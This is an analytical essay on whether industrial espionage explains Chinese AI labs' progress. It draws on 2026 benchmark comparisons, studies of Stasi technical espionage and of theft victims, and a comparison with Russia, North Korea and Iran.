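Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

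K3 looks weaker on broader tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to coding and agents. Another blog post, *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, notes that K3's unofficial ECI fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

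K3 had large weaknesses in mathematics and hacking. It solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In hacking tests by the British and American governments, it scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

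In October, Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. But in December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a score of 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. A finished model's score shouldn't fall eight points in six weeks, so either Artificial Analysis revised its index or one of the figures is wrong.

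K3.1 Pro also did poorly on a test of engineering judgement listed on the page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, scoring 16.7% against 50.6% for the best Claude model. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, so even a leading American company can be far behind on a particular test.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Percentages can't be converted directly into months, because the last few points on a test may take longer to gain than the first fifty.

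### The Chinese companies close behind

For each company, the table lists one model from the second half of 2025 and one from the first half of 2026, with Epoch AI's ECI scores in brackets.

| Company | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November (145.6) | Kimi K2.6, 20 April (151.6) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, 24 September (144.9) | Qwen 3.6 Max preview, 20 April (150.2) |
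| Z.AI | GLM-4.7, 22 December (144.6) | GLM-5.1, 7 April (149.9) |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, 1 December (146.5) | V4 Pro, 24 April |
| MiniMax | M2, October | M2.5, February |
| ByteDance | Seed 1.8, December | Seed 2.0, February |
| StepFun | Step 3, July | Step 3.5 Flash, February |

The four scored models from 2025 are within two points of each other, as are the three from April 2026. Epoch's margins of error are wider than that, so the index can't reliably rank the models within either group. The best American model in April, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. Xiaomi, better known for phones, had joined the group by October, when *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) listed its model among those that K3.1 Pro had overtaken.

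Release dates exaggerate how closely the companies move together. Z.AI, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba all released models between 11 and 16 February 2026, just before the Lunar New Year holiday, when Chinese companies compete for attention. Their models' similar scores are better evidence that the companies are progressing at a similar pace.

The table also leaves out companies that fell behind. Dozens of Chinese companies built language models in 2023. Since then, 01.AI has stopped training very large models, and Baichuan has turned to medicine.

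### What simultaneous arrival can rule out

If a spy had brought one company a decisive training method and the company had kept it secret, that company should have pulled well ahead of its Chinese competitors. None of the four companies with scores did, which is good evidence that no single secret held by one company explains China's progress.

The presence of many Chinese labs near the frontier at the same time is weaker evidence against separate thefts, because its strength depends on how easy theft is. If four companies each try to steal a decisive method, and each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.16%. If each has an 80% chance, it rises to 41%. People who believe that American labs leak almost everything would therefore expect several Chinese companies to advance together.

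The companies' progress isn't independent, because they read the same papers, build on each other's open-weight models and hire each other's staff. For example, Luo Fuli, who helped develop DeepSeek-V2, later moved to Xiaomi to lead work on its models. Distillation would also help several companies at once, because they can all query the same American models.

A stolen method could spread in the same ways. If DeepSeek, for example, stole a method and published it as its own work, it should have a lead of at least a few months while its competitors read the paper and trained new models. DeepSeek had no such lead with reasoning models. On 20 January 2025, it released R1 and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, which was trained with a broadly similar kind of reinforcement learning. Neither company could have learned the method from the other's paper, but both had seen OpenAI announce o1.

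| Explanation | Would several companies arrive together? | Effect of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One company stole the decisive secret and kept it | Unlikely | Much weaker |
| Several companies stole secrets separately | Only if theft is easy | Weaker if theft is hard |
| One company stole a method and published it | Yes, after a delay | Little changed |
| The state gave stolen secrets to many companies | Yes | Little changed |
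| All distilled the same American models | Yes | Little changed |
| All shared papers, staff and open models | Yes | Little changed |

State distribution is the most important possibility for the question of espionage. The unpublished Google research that China reportedly circulated among its students would be an example. But if a state gave decisive methods to the whole industry, it would have to explain them to thousands of engineers at competing companies. Many of these engineers publish their work and change jobs, so the secret would be hard to keep. The failures of 01.AI and Baichuan also count slightly against state distribution, although both companies may simply have lacked money.

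### Whether fast following is unusual

Companies outside China have also tried to catch up with the American leaders. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023. Two years later its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch's index, level with OpenAI's o3, which was then three months old. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. The company then hired researchers from OpenAI and other competitors, and a year later its Muse Spark scored 155.1, about two months after the first American models reached that level.

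France's Mistral, also founded in 2023, did less well. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 in an earlier edition of the index, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier. Mistral could read the same papers and download the same open models as everyone else, so those alone can't have been enough to keep up. It had much less money than xAI or Meta to spend on chips and researchers.

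Staying close behind the frontier is therefore fairly ordinary for a company with plenty of chips and experienced staff. Chinese companies have done it with fewer chips, which is harder to explain. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used 5×10^26 operations to train Grok 4. Alibaba used about a hundredth of that to train a Qwen3 model that was released the same month and scored 145.8. Grok 4 is an extreme comparison, since Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, a stronger model, is only about 14 times Alibaba's figure.

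Efficient design, distillation and theft could all make up for a lack of compute. OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, used about as much training compute as Alibaba's and scored 140.8, so Chinese labs aren't the only ones to save compute. OpenAI, however, could distill from its own larger models.

### What a steady lag means

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier since 2023 without falling far behind, although the gap has varied. Copying could produce such a lag. If Chinese companies need seven months to obtain, understand and use each American advance, they will always be about seven months behind, however fast the leaders move.

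A constant shortage of compute predicts the same thing. Effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year, so a company with equally good methods but *k* times less compute should trail by:

lag in months = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(15)

For a tenfold shortage, the lag is about ten months, close to the eight to ten months that private benchmarks show and about three months more than Epoch's average. But the calculation assumes that the Chinese company already knows every method its American competitors use. A company that knew less should be further behind, so something must be helping Chinese companies make up for what they don't know. Their own inventions and distillation are the best-documented candidates, but the calculation does not rule out theft.

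The tenfold figure is also rough. Alibaba and ByteDance have more compute than MiniMax or Z.AI, and smuggling makes China's supply hard to estimate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

Tighter chip controls should lengthen Chinese labs' lag if compute determines it, while better security and blocked accounts should lengthen it if copying does. Both kinds of restriction tightened in 2026, so a longer lag in 2027 won't be enough to identify the cause, as with DeepSeek's next releases.

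Models that American companies hold back offer a better test of espionage, because outsiders cannot distil them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161. Kimi K3 came out almost five months later with an estimated ECI of 155.5. If spies had passed Moonshot the weights of Mythos, it could have released something much stronger, though it might have chosen to hide the theft. The theft of training methods is harder to rule out, because Moonshot would have needed time and a lot of compute to use them.

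## Economic studies of what industrial espionage yields

Benchmark results can't show how much of a country's AI progress comes from stolen knowledge. Economists have tried to measure the effect of espionage in older industries by comparing industries and companies that spies targeted heavily with others they mostly left alone. Their best evidence comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept a catalogue of the technical information its spies sent home.

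### The Stasi's catalogue

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how much spying did for the East German economy. It uses the catalogue of scientific and technical intelligence kept by the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, which survived the fall of the regime only by luck. The catalogue lists what the Stasi's spies delivered, whereas most research on espionage covers only the thefts that somebody detected.

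The catalogue lists 189,725 items that arrived between 1968 and 1989, though the first two years and the last are incomplete. Stasi specialists had given each item a date, a source and a set of keywords. In a draft with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) explain that they took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industries. An item tagged with electrochemistry, microelectronics and crystal growing, for example, counted towards both chemicals and electronics.

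Of the 151,627 items they could place this way, 100,279 concerned office machines, computers and electronics. Half of the 2,968 informants delivered about four items or fewer each, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

Factories could also request what they needed. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, which made optics and electronics, applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered related material in May and June 1988, and the chip technology that September.

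### From stolen items to productivity

Glitz and Meyersson measured progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. If two factories have the same workforce and equally valuable machines but one produces twice as much, its TFP is twice as high. The economists tested whether the gap between West and East German TFP in an industry narrowed more after the Stasi had received more information about that industry:

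change in gap = β × (items ÷ output) + γ × patent gap + δ × starting gap + industry effect + year effect + error

- The gap is the logarithm of West German TFP minus the logarithm of East German TFP. The equation explains how it changes over the next three years.
- Items ÷ output is the number of stolen items about the industry over the previous three years, per €1 million of its output. A negative β means that the gap narrowed after the Stasi received more of them.
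- The patent gap compares the two countries' patent applications, also relative to output. It stands in for each side's own research.
- The starting gap allows for industries that catch up faster because they are further behind.
- The industry effect covers anything permanently different about an industry, and the year effect covers anything that hit all industries at once, such as an oil shock.
- The error is whatever remains.

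Glitz and Meyersson estimated β at −0.052. The standard deviation of inflows was about 1.4 items per €1 million, so in an industry that received that many more, the gap should have shrunk by 0.052 × 1.4 = 0.073, or about 7%, over three years.

The direction of cause and effect is uncertain. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, shows East German production of computers and polyester rising and falling with the flow of secrets about them. But factories requested secrets, so a factory that already planned to make more computers may have asked for more information about them.

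To deal with this, the economists used instruments, variables that change the flow of secrets but shouldn't affect productivity in any other way. The first predicted each industry's later inflow from what informants already active in 1970 were sending that year and how much they sent in total afterwards. A chemist recruited in the 1960s would probably still be sending chemical secrets in 1985, whatever East German factories needed by then. The second used the departure of informants who had supplied at least 20 items a year about an industry. The reasons they stopped are not in the records.

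| Method | Estimate of β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.052 | 0.011 |
| Informants already active in 1970 | −0.072 | 0.150 |
| Departures of productive informants | −0.120 | 0.149 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if espionage had no effect. The estimates from both instruments are larger than the ordinary regression estimate but much less certain, mainly because there are only 16 industries to compare.

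Placebo tests also support the result. The draft reports that East German spying had no effect on the TFP gap between West Germany and other developed countries. If the spies had merely targeted industries in which West Germany was slowing down, those gaps should have changed too. The timing also fits, since the gap in output per worker widened after productive informants left, but not noticeably in the years when they were leaving.

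Other checks are less reassuring. When the economists measured output per worker instead of TFP, β was −0.039, or −0.025 without electronics, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The productivity data also imply, implausibly, that East Germany's energy and water utilities had about 64% higher TFP than West Germany's. A constant error of this kind would do little harm because the industry effect absorbs it, but an error that changed over time could distort the result.

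### What the 13.3% means

Glitz and Meyersson conclude that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German TFP would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. This is a percentage of the ratio, so its size in percentage points depends on how productive East Germany was. Across the 16 industries, a simple geometric average of the appendix's figures for 1970 to 1989 puts East German TFP at about 23% of West Germany's. If that ratio is used for illustration, the calculation is:

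23% × (1 − 0.133) ≈ 20%

Spying therefore gained East Germany about three percentage points. It made the country about 15% more productive than it would otherwise have been (1 ÷ 0.867 ≈ 1.15). The American Economic Association gives the same figure and puts the benefit at roughly €10 billion a year.

ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) says that without espionage the gap between the two economies would have been more than 13% larger. But in the example, East Germany's shortfall grows only from 77% to 80% of the West German level, or by about 4%.

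The 13.3% can be roughly reconstructed from the regression. The average industry received about 1.5 items per €1 million of output every three years, which narrowed its gap by 1.5 × 0.052, or about 0.08. But the estimate of δ was −0.564, which means that an industry lost more than half of any unusual gain within three years and kept about 44%. Adding each new gain to what remained of the earlier ones gives:

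0.08 + (0.08 × 0.44) + (0.08 × 0.44²) + … ≈ 0.14

Widening the gap by 0.14 on the logarithmic scale lowers the ratio by about 13%. Most of the benefit would have faded within a few years if the spying had stopped, so East Germany needed a constant supply of secrets to keep its advantage.

### A few good items, and less research at home

Glitz and Meyersson found that most of the gains came from the relatively few items that Stasi evaluators had graded as high quality, out of the thousands they received.

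Returns were also larger in East German industries closer to the West German technological frontier. Stronger industries' greater ability to use stolen knowledge seems to have outweighed the chance that they would soon have made the same discoveries themselves.

Espionage also appears to have crowded out East Germany's own research. Each additional stolen item per €1 million of output was associated with about 0.14 fewer patent applications per €1 million later, compared with an average of about 0.3 across East German industries. Some of this drop may not reflect lost research, because a factory working from a stolen West German design had less to patent.

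Chinese companies seem to have reacted the opposite way when the United States restricted their access to technology. In a 2025 study, Liu, Liu, Makarin and Wen found that companies affected by a 2007 American export rule increased their R&D spending by 49%. Higher spending doesn't guarantee equal progress, since a company may be paying to reinvent something it used to buy. But the result suggests that a country without spies would do more research of its own. An estimate that removes the stolen information but changes nothing else will therefore tend to exaggerate the gains from espionage.

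### The historians' objections

Historians of the Stasi's technical espionage are less impressed by it. Kristie Macrakis concluded in a 2008 book that it ultimately failed. In her view, the secrecy that spying required clashed with the openness that science needs, and East German innovation suffered as the state put more and more resources into theft. Glitz and Meyersson report patent results that support her second point, but still consider the programme a success overall.

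In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin questions the Stasi's methods and economic importance. He examines the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, and argues that the agency wasted considerable time and resources on it.

Microelectronics is the historians' best example. The East German government made computer technology a priority in the 1970s, and its spies targeted companies such as IBM and Siemens. In 1988 the government presented samples of its own one-megabit chip, but it never mass-produced the chip. The electronics industry received about 5.3 stolen items per €1 million of output, more than three times the average for all industries, but its total factor productivity averaged only about 12% of West Germany's.

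Both sides could be right, because they make different comparisons. The economists compare East Germany with a hypothetical East Germany that didn't spy. The historians mostly compare it with what its leaders hoped for, or with what the same money and engineers might have achieved elsewhere. The economists' comparison is the right one for deciding whether espionage accelerated progress. TFP also accounts for some of the waste, because an expensive chip factory counts as capital and lowers TFP if it produces little.

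The historians' evidence is still a good reason not to judge espionage by how much material was stolen. But a case study of chips can't show what happened in polyester or machine building, where a modest improvement may have gone unnoticed.

### What theft costs the victim

American data cover victims much better than thieves. Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known cases from 1995 to 2024 in which someone stole or tried to steal American companies' secrets. The thief delivered the information to its intended recipient in 126 of the cases, and 129 of the cases involved China. They compared each publicly traded victim with other companies in the same industry and year. Five years after a successful theft began, victims' revenue was about 40% lower than the comparison predicted. Their R&D spending fell by a similar amount, though more gradually and less consistently.

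The economists then ran the same test on companies where the theft had failed. In one case, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded its secrets before leaving for a job at a Japanese competitor's Shanghai office, but the authorities arrested him before he could hand the secrets over. The companies in these failed cases did not decline, which is evidence against the possibility that spies simply tended to choose companies that were about to decline. The difference in revenue between companies with successful thefts and those with failed ones is statistically clear, but the difference in R&D spending is not.

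The test is clever, but it rests on only 38 failed attempts. A badly run company might fail to stop thieves and also lose customers for other reasons. Kao and Tadepalli found no significant differences between the two groups beforehand, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The losses are also surprisingly large for one stolen secret, given that more than half of the victims were among the three biggest listed companies in their industry. The public record may contain the most damaging thefts, because companies and prosecutors have more reason to pursue them. The revenue losses came entirely from cases in which the victim claimed above-median damages.

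### Why the victim's loss is not the thief's gain

Estimates of the cost of espionage are common, but they can't show how far a rival country has advanced. The 2017 draft, for example, quotes an FBI figure of about $19 billion a year for the American economy.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a secret process until a foreign competitor steals the process and cuts prices. The company's annual profit falls to $60 million, the competitor earns $10 million and customers save $30 million. The company loses four times as much as the competitor gains. If the competitor would have developed the process itself a year later, the theft advances its technology by one year, however large the damages are.

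Industrial espionage can help a competitor without teaching it any technology. Between 2003 and 2009, a manager at the Chinese plant of Orbit, an American maker of irrigation equipment, gave a Chinese competitor details of Orbit's prices. The competitor used them to undercut Orbit.

Espionage can also help the spying country more than it hurts the target. In East Germany, more spying went with faster growth in output per worker, while the estimated loss in West Germany was about a quarter the size of that gain and not clearly different from zero. According to the draft, this is because the two countries' industries hardly competed, so East German factories could learn from West German ones without taking their customers.

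Kao and Tadepalli tried to measure China's gain directly but could rarely trace the stolen information. Only 27 of their cases involved a suspected company that was publicly traded, so they looked instead at national exports in the industries spies had targeted. Ten years after the first successful theft, American exports in those industries were about 40% lower, but there was no sign that China had gained market share. China's exports fell at first and then recovered.

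That is weak evidence that the thefts were useless to China. Chinese exports also rose in industries where theft had failed, so the failed cases provide a clean comparison for the United States but not for China. Export figures also leave out domestic sales, so they would not show the benefit to China if a Chinese factory used a stolen design to replace imported parts.

A victim's losses can also narrow the gap between two countries without speeding up the follower. If theft led an American company to cut its research by 40%, a Chinese competitor would get closer even if it learned nothing. There is no sign of this in AI, where the leading American companies have kept increasing their spending.

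### How far the results apply to AI

The East German study is good evidence against the strongest form of the tacit knowledge argument, that stolen documents are almost worthless without the people who wrote them. East Germany stole on a huge scale and got a measurable benefit. But the size of that benefit isn't a reliable guide to how much espionage has helped Chinese AI, because the circumstances were so different.

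BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of an early version of the research, lists several limits to the findings: East Germany had a planned economy and faced an extensive Western trade embargo, and spying technology has since changed fundamentally. The summary still describes the findings as relevant to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

The embargo is probably the most important difference. Foreign investment, migration and ordinary trade brought East Germany relatively little Western technology, so a stolen document often contained something its engineers couldn't get elsewhere. Chinese AI companies can read foreign papers, download open models and hire people who have worked abroad. American chip controls somewhat resemble the old embargo, but they restrict hardware more than knowledge, and a stolen training method can only partly make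 up for missing chips.

The finding about high-quality items applies more readily to AI. One good training method may help a rival more than thousands of documents like those Linwei Ding copied from Google. The small number of known thefts is therefore not strong evidence that espionage had little effect.

It is less clear whether the larger returns near the frontier mean that China, whose AI industry is close to America's, would profit greatly from theft. Even East Germany's machine builders, one of its stronger manufacturing industries, had only about a quarter of West Germany's TFP, whereas a competitor half a year behind may find the same method itself within months.

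The same percentage gain from espionage also saves less time in a faster-growing field. TFP in the average West German industry grew by about 1% a year, so East Germany's 15% gain was equivalent to roughly 15 years of growth. Effective compute at the AI frontier grows about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a 15% gain in efficiency is equivalent to 12 × ln(1.15) ÷ ln(15), or about 0.6 months of growth. However, TFP and computing efficiency are different measures, and a stolen AI method could easily save more than 15%.

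Kao and Tadepalli's results are consistent with this. Victims lost the most revenue in industries that spent relatively little on R&D. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that stolen technology goes out of date more slowly in those industries, but they admit that other explanations fit, such as thinner profit margins. If they are right, AI companies should lose less from any single theft than makers of paint or plastics do.

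Even if β were the same for Chinese AI as for East German industry, nobody outside China's intelligence services could use it to estimate the gain, because the calculation also requires the number of stolen items. Glitz and Meyersson had that number only because the East German state collapsed and its files became available to researchers.

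## States with strong spy services and weak AI industries

Skilled spies are not enough to bring a country's AI close to the frontier. Russia, North Korea and Iran steal technology from richer countries, as China does, but none of them has a model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones. France and South Korea have stronger AI companies than these three and no public record of spying on AI labs.

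### What the three states' spies can steal

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has repeatedly broken into large technology companies. In 2020 it hid malicious code in a software update from SolarWinds, an American company, and used the code to enter US government agencies and private firms, including Microsoft, where it viewed source code. The SVR got into Microsoft again in late 2023, read senior executives' emails and used what it learned to reach more source code. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner at the time, but nothing public suggests that the hackers took an AI model or a training method.

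North Korea's hackers are at least as active. Collins (2026), in *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*, reports that some of them get jobs at Western technology companies and send their salaries home. (The "almost half" and CrowdStrike's 58% for China must be shares of different totals, since they add up to more than 100%.) Their main aim is money. According to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026), they were behind 89% of the reported losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. But they also steal technology. In March 2024, South Korea's intelligence agency said that North Korean hackers had broken into at least two chip equipment makers and stolen product designs.

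In the best-known Iranian case, American prosecutors in 2018 charged nine Iranians with hacking 144 American universities and 176 foreign ones, partly for the Revolutionary Guard, and stealing more than 31 terabytes of research and other data.

### The models they have

Russia's two main AI developers are Sber, the technology group built around the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and Yandex, the country's largest internet company. Sber trains its GigaChat models from scratch, according to its paper *GigaChat Family* (2025). Dubow (2025) wrote in The Moscow Times in January that Russian models trailed American ones even in Russian, and that the gap was growing.

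Anton Frolov, who runs Sberbank's work on generative AI, told the state news outlet Vesti (2026) in October that Russia was about six months behind China and perhaps twelve months behind the best American models. The bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, had also put the lag behind China at six months, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026).

Sber's own results suggest that six months is, if anything, optimistic. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the documentation for Sber's mid-2026 flagship, gives the model an average score of 60.1 across 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. Several of the tests are in Russian, which should favour GigaChat. On a test of command-line work, GigaChat scored 13.5 and DeepSeek 29.2. DeepSeek had already replaced V3.2 with V4 by then. *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (Chugueva, 2026) reports that Sber unveiled GigaChat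 4 in November with a context window of a million tokens. V4 had offered the same since April.

Most other Russian models start from Chinese weights. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) describes tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, which found that four of the five leading Russian systems were built on Alibaba's Qwen. The exception was GigaChat, whose developers said DeepSeek's V3 had inspired it. Yandex's documentation confirms that the company began training with Qwen's weights. Customers on Yandex's business platform also use Chinese models directly. Qwen and DeepSeek handled about 35% of the platform's tokens in the first half of 2026, and Yandex's own models 54%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

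North Korea has released no general-purpose model that outsiders can test. Its researchers have worked on AI since the 1990s, on problems such as forecasting air pollution, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*. Iranian developers have mostly adapted small foreign models to Persian. In 2024, for example, a Tehran company released Dorna, a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

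### What the lagging countries lack

| Country | Compute | Investment | Researchers | Technology firms | Chip sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Imports of AI-related chips in 2024 were 84% below pre-war levels | $1.5–2.5 billion for AI hardware, all companies together | Strong in mathematics; many have left | Sber, Yandex | Yes |
| North Korea | Three working chip plants; smuggled GPUs | Almost entirely state money | 161 AI papers in 2017–23 | No competitive private sector | Yes |
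| Iran | No reliable public total | Little foreign money | Many have left | Local versions of Amazon and Uber | Yes |
| France | Can buy American chips | €1.7 billion for Mistral in one 2025 funding round | Mistral's founders came from Google and Meta | Mistral | No |
| South Korea | Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply over 260,000 GPUs | Large industrial groups and the state | Many engineers, some emigration | LG, Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage | No |

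The Russian import figure comes from the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* (2026), which says the figure misses some shipments through third countries. Those grey-market shipments have also fallen, from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) reports that Russia's own factories can mass-produce only chips with features of 90 to 180 nanometres, a level that leading manufacturers passed about two decades ago.

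The North Korean figures are less certain. The count of papers excludes domestic journals. It comes from Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*, which gives about 860,000 for China. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) also cautions that publications aren't proportional to technical ability. The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025) is the source for the plants, and Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) is the source for the smuggled GPUs.

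People who study Russia disagree about which shortage matters most. Frolov blames limited access to chips. The economist Aleksei Kiselev puts more weight on institutions, arguing in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) that innovators don't build much where courts can't protect their property. In Iran, sanctions helped local technology companies grow in the 2010s by keeping foreign competitors out, but members of the elite then seized the successful ones.

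Russia's earlier record counts against an explanation based on institutions alone. In June 2022 Yandex published the weights of YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model that it had trained on 800 Nvidia A100 chips. It came two years after OpenAI's larger GPT-3, but few companies anywhere had released anything comparable. Russian courts were no more independent then. The supply of chips and people did change afterwards. Some senior members of Yandex's language-model team left for jobs abroad, and a few ended up at OpenAI, according to a source cited in The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race*.

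### Neither sufficient nor necessary

A capable spy service is not enough to give a country a competitive AI industry. The most likely reason is that a country's gains from espionage depend on what it can absorb, which would fit the finding that East Germany gained more in industries nearer the frontier. Russia's domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Security Service (FSB), planned an AI assistant that would search media reports and restricted databases for its officers, but the contractor failed to deliver it, according to *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026).

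France and South Korea suggest that espionage isn't necessary either, at least for building respectable models. In France, Mistral's founders brought experience from their previous jobs at Google DeepMind and Meta. LG and Upstage trained their own models for South Korea's national contest.

France and South Korea are weaker evidence than they seem that a country can build strong AI without espionage. A former head of France's foreign intelligence service said publicly in 1991 that he had set up a unit to collect American business and technology secrets, so the lack of a known case of French AI espionage may only mean that nobody has caught one. French and South Korean models also don't match China's best, and Mistral's, for example, have trailed DeepSeek's. No other country has come as close to the United States in AI as China has, so there is no example of a country doing so without espionage.

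### How much the comparison can bear

The five countries differ in wealth, size, politics and trade as well as in spying. With so few cases, nobody could separate the effect of espionage from the effects of those other differences, even if the amount stolen were known.

A more basic problem is that these countries can show what stolen AI secrets are worth only if they have stolen some. There is no public evidence that Russia, North Korea or Iran has taken a frontier lab's methods. North Korea's hackers have mostly gone after money, and Russia's SVR may have wanted Microsoft's emails more than its research. If these states never obtained AI secrets, their weak models show only that a good spy service doesn't help a country's AI industry when it isn't spying for that industry.

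The comparison is harder to explain for people who think the labs leak almost everything. Harris and Harris wrote that powers other than China had probably penetrated the labs too. If Russia is one of those powers, it has had the secrets for years and still builds on Qwen. The natural reply is that Russia lacks the chips to use the secrets.

That reply is reasonable, as a rough calculation shows. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend at least $635 billion on capital projects in 2026, about 250 times the upper estimate of Russia's AI hardware budget. The formula used earlier for Chinese labs converts such a shortage into months, and a fourfold gain in efficiency from stolen methods divides the shortage by four:

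| Compute shortage | Lag without theft | Lag with a fourfold gain | Share of lag removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250-fold (Russia) | 24 months | 18 months | 25% |
| 10-fold (many Chinese labs) | 10 months | 4 months | 60% |

The Russian row exaggerates the shortage, because the American total includes ordinary cloud services and no single lab has all of it. If the shortage were only 50-fold, the lag without theft would still be 17 months. The table also overstates what Russia would gain from theft, because it assumes that both countries could fully exploit the stolen methods.

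In this example, theft gains Russia six months, which is a material acceleration, but its AI industry still looks weak because it remains so far behind. So a country's failure to reach the frontier doesn't show that espionage gained it nothing. The same theft removes most of China's lag in the example, because China already has the chips, engineers and companies to make use of what it steals. Russia's experience is therefore no guide to how much espionage contributed to China's progress, though it is evidence against the idea that spying could have replaced chips, engineers and companies.

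### Why weights might be an exception

Absorptive capacity matters less when a state steals a finished model. Sber's instructions for running the 432-billion-parameter GigaChat 3.5 Ultra use eight chips, whereas DeepSeek needed 2,048 to pre-train V3. A few dozen smuggled servers could run several copies of a frontier model for a government office, but they are far too few to train one. By this reasoning, stolen weights would help a state with a weak AI industry more than one with a strong industry, because the weaker state has no model nearly as good.

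Yandex has tried something similar lawfully. It says that a full training cycle for its Alice model, starting from the weights of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, took about a tenth of the time it would have taken from scratch. Another developer's weights can evidently make up for a large shortage of compute.

But Yandex's experience also shows why a weak state may have little need to steal. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to ten months, depending on the test. A state that is a year or more behind can close part of the gap by downloading an open model. Theft would close only the rest, and provide any ability, such as hacking, in which open models are especially weak.

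No state with a weak AI industry has shown the signs expected if it had stolen a frontier model and passed it to its companies. A domestic service would have improved suddenly, with no evidence of the chips needed to train it. It would do well on private tests as well as public ones, and its answers would resemble those of one American model. Its developers would have no reason to go on adapting Qwen. Russian law would also make a stolen model awkward to sell at home. From March 2027, stricter rules for models with official "sovereign" or "national" status will allow foreign components only under open licences.

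An intelligence agency could instead keep the model on its own servers, where none of those signs would appear. Outsiders have seen little of such use, and what they have seen involves ordinary software. In August 2026 a South Korean security company found that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up Ollama and GPT4All, free programs for running downloadable models on one's own computers (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says*, 2026). A group without stolen weights would use such programs, but one group's tools are weak evidence of what a more secretive unit might have.

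The clearest sign of secret use would be hacking that open models can't do. Even Kimi K3, an open model, did less than half as well as leading American models on government hacking tests. If North Korean or Russian hackers began to automate attacks at the American models' level, they would have to be using something other than an open model. Disguised accounts with an American company would be a simpler explanation than stolen weights, and the company could check its logs for them.
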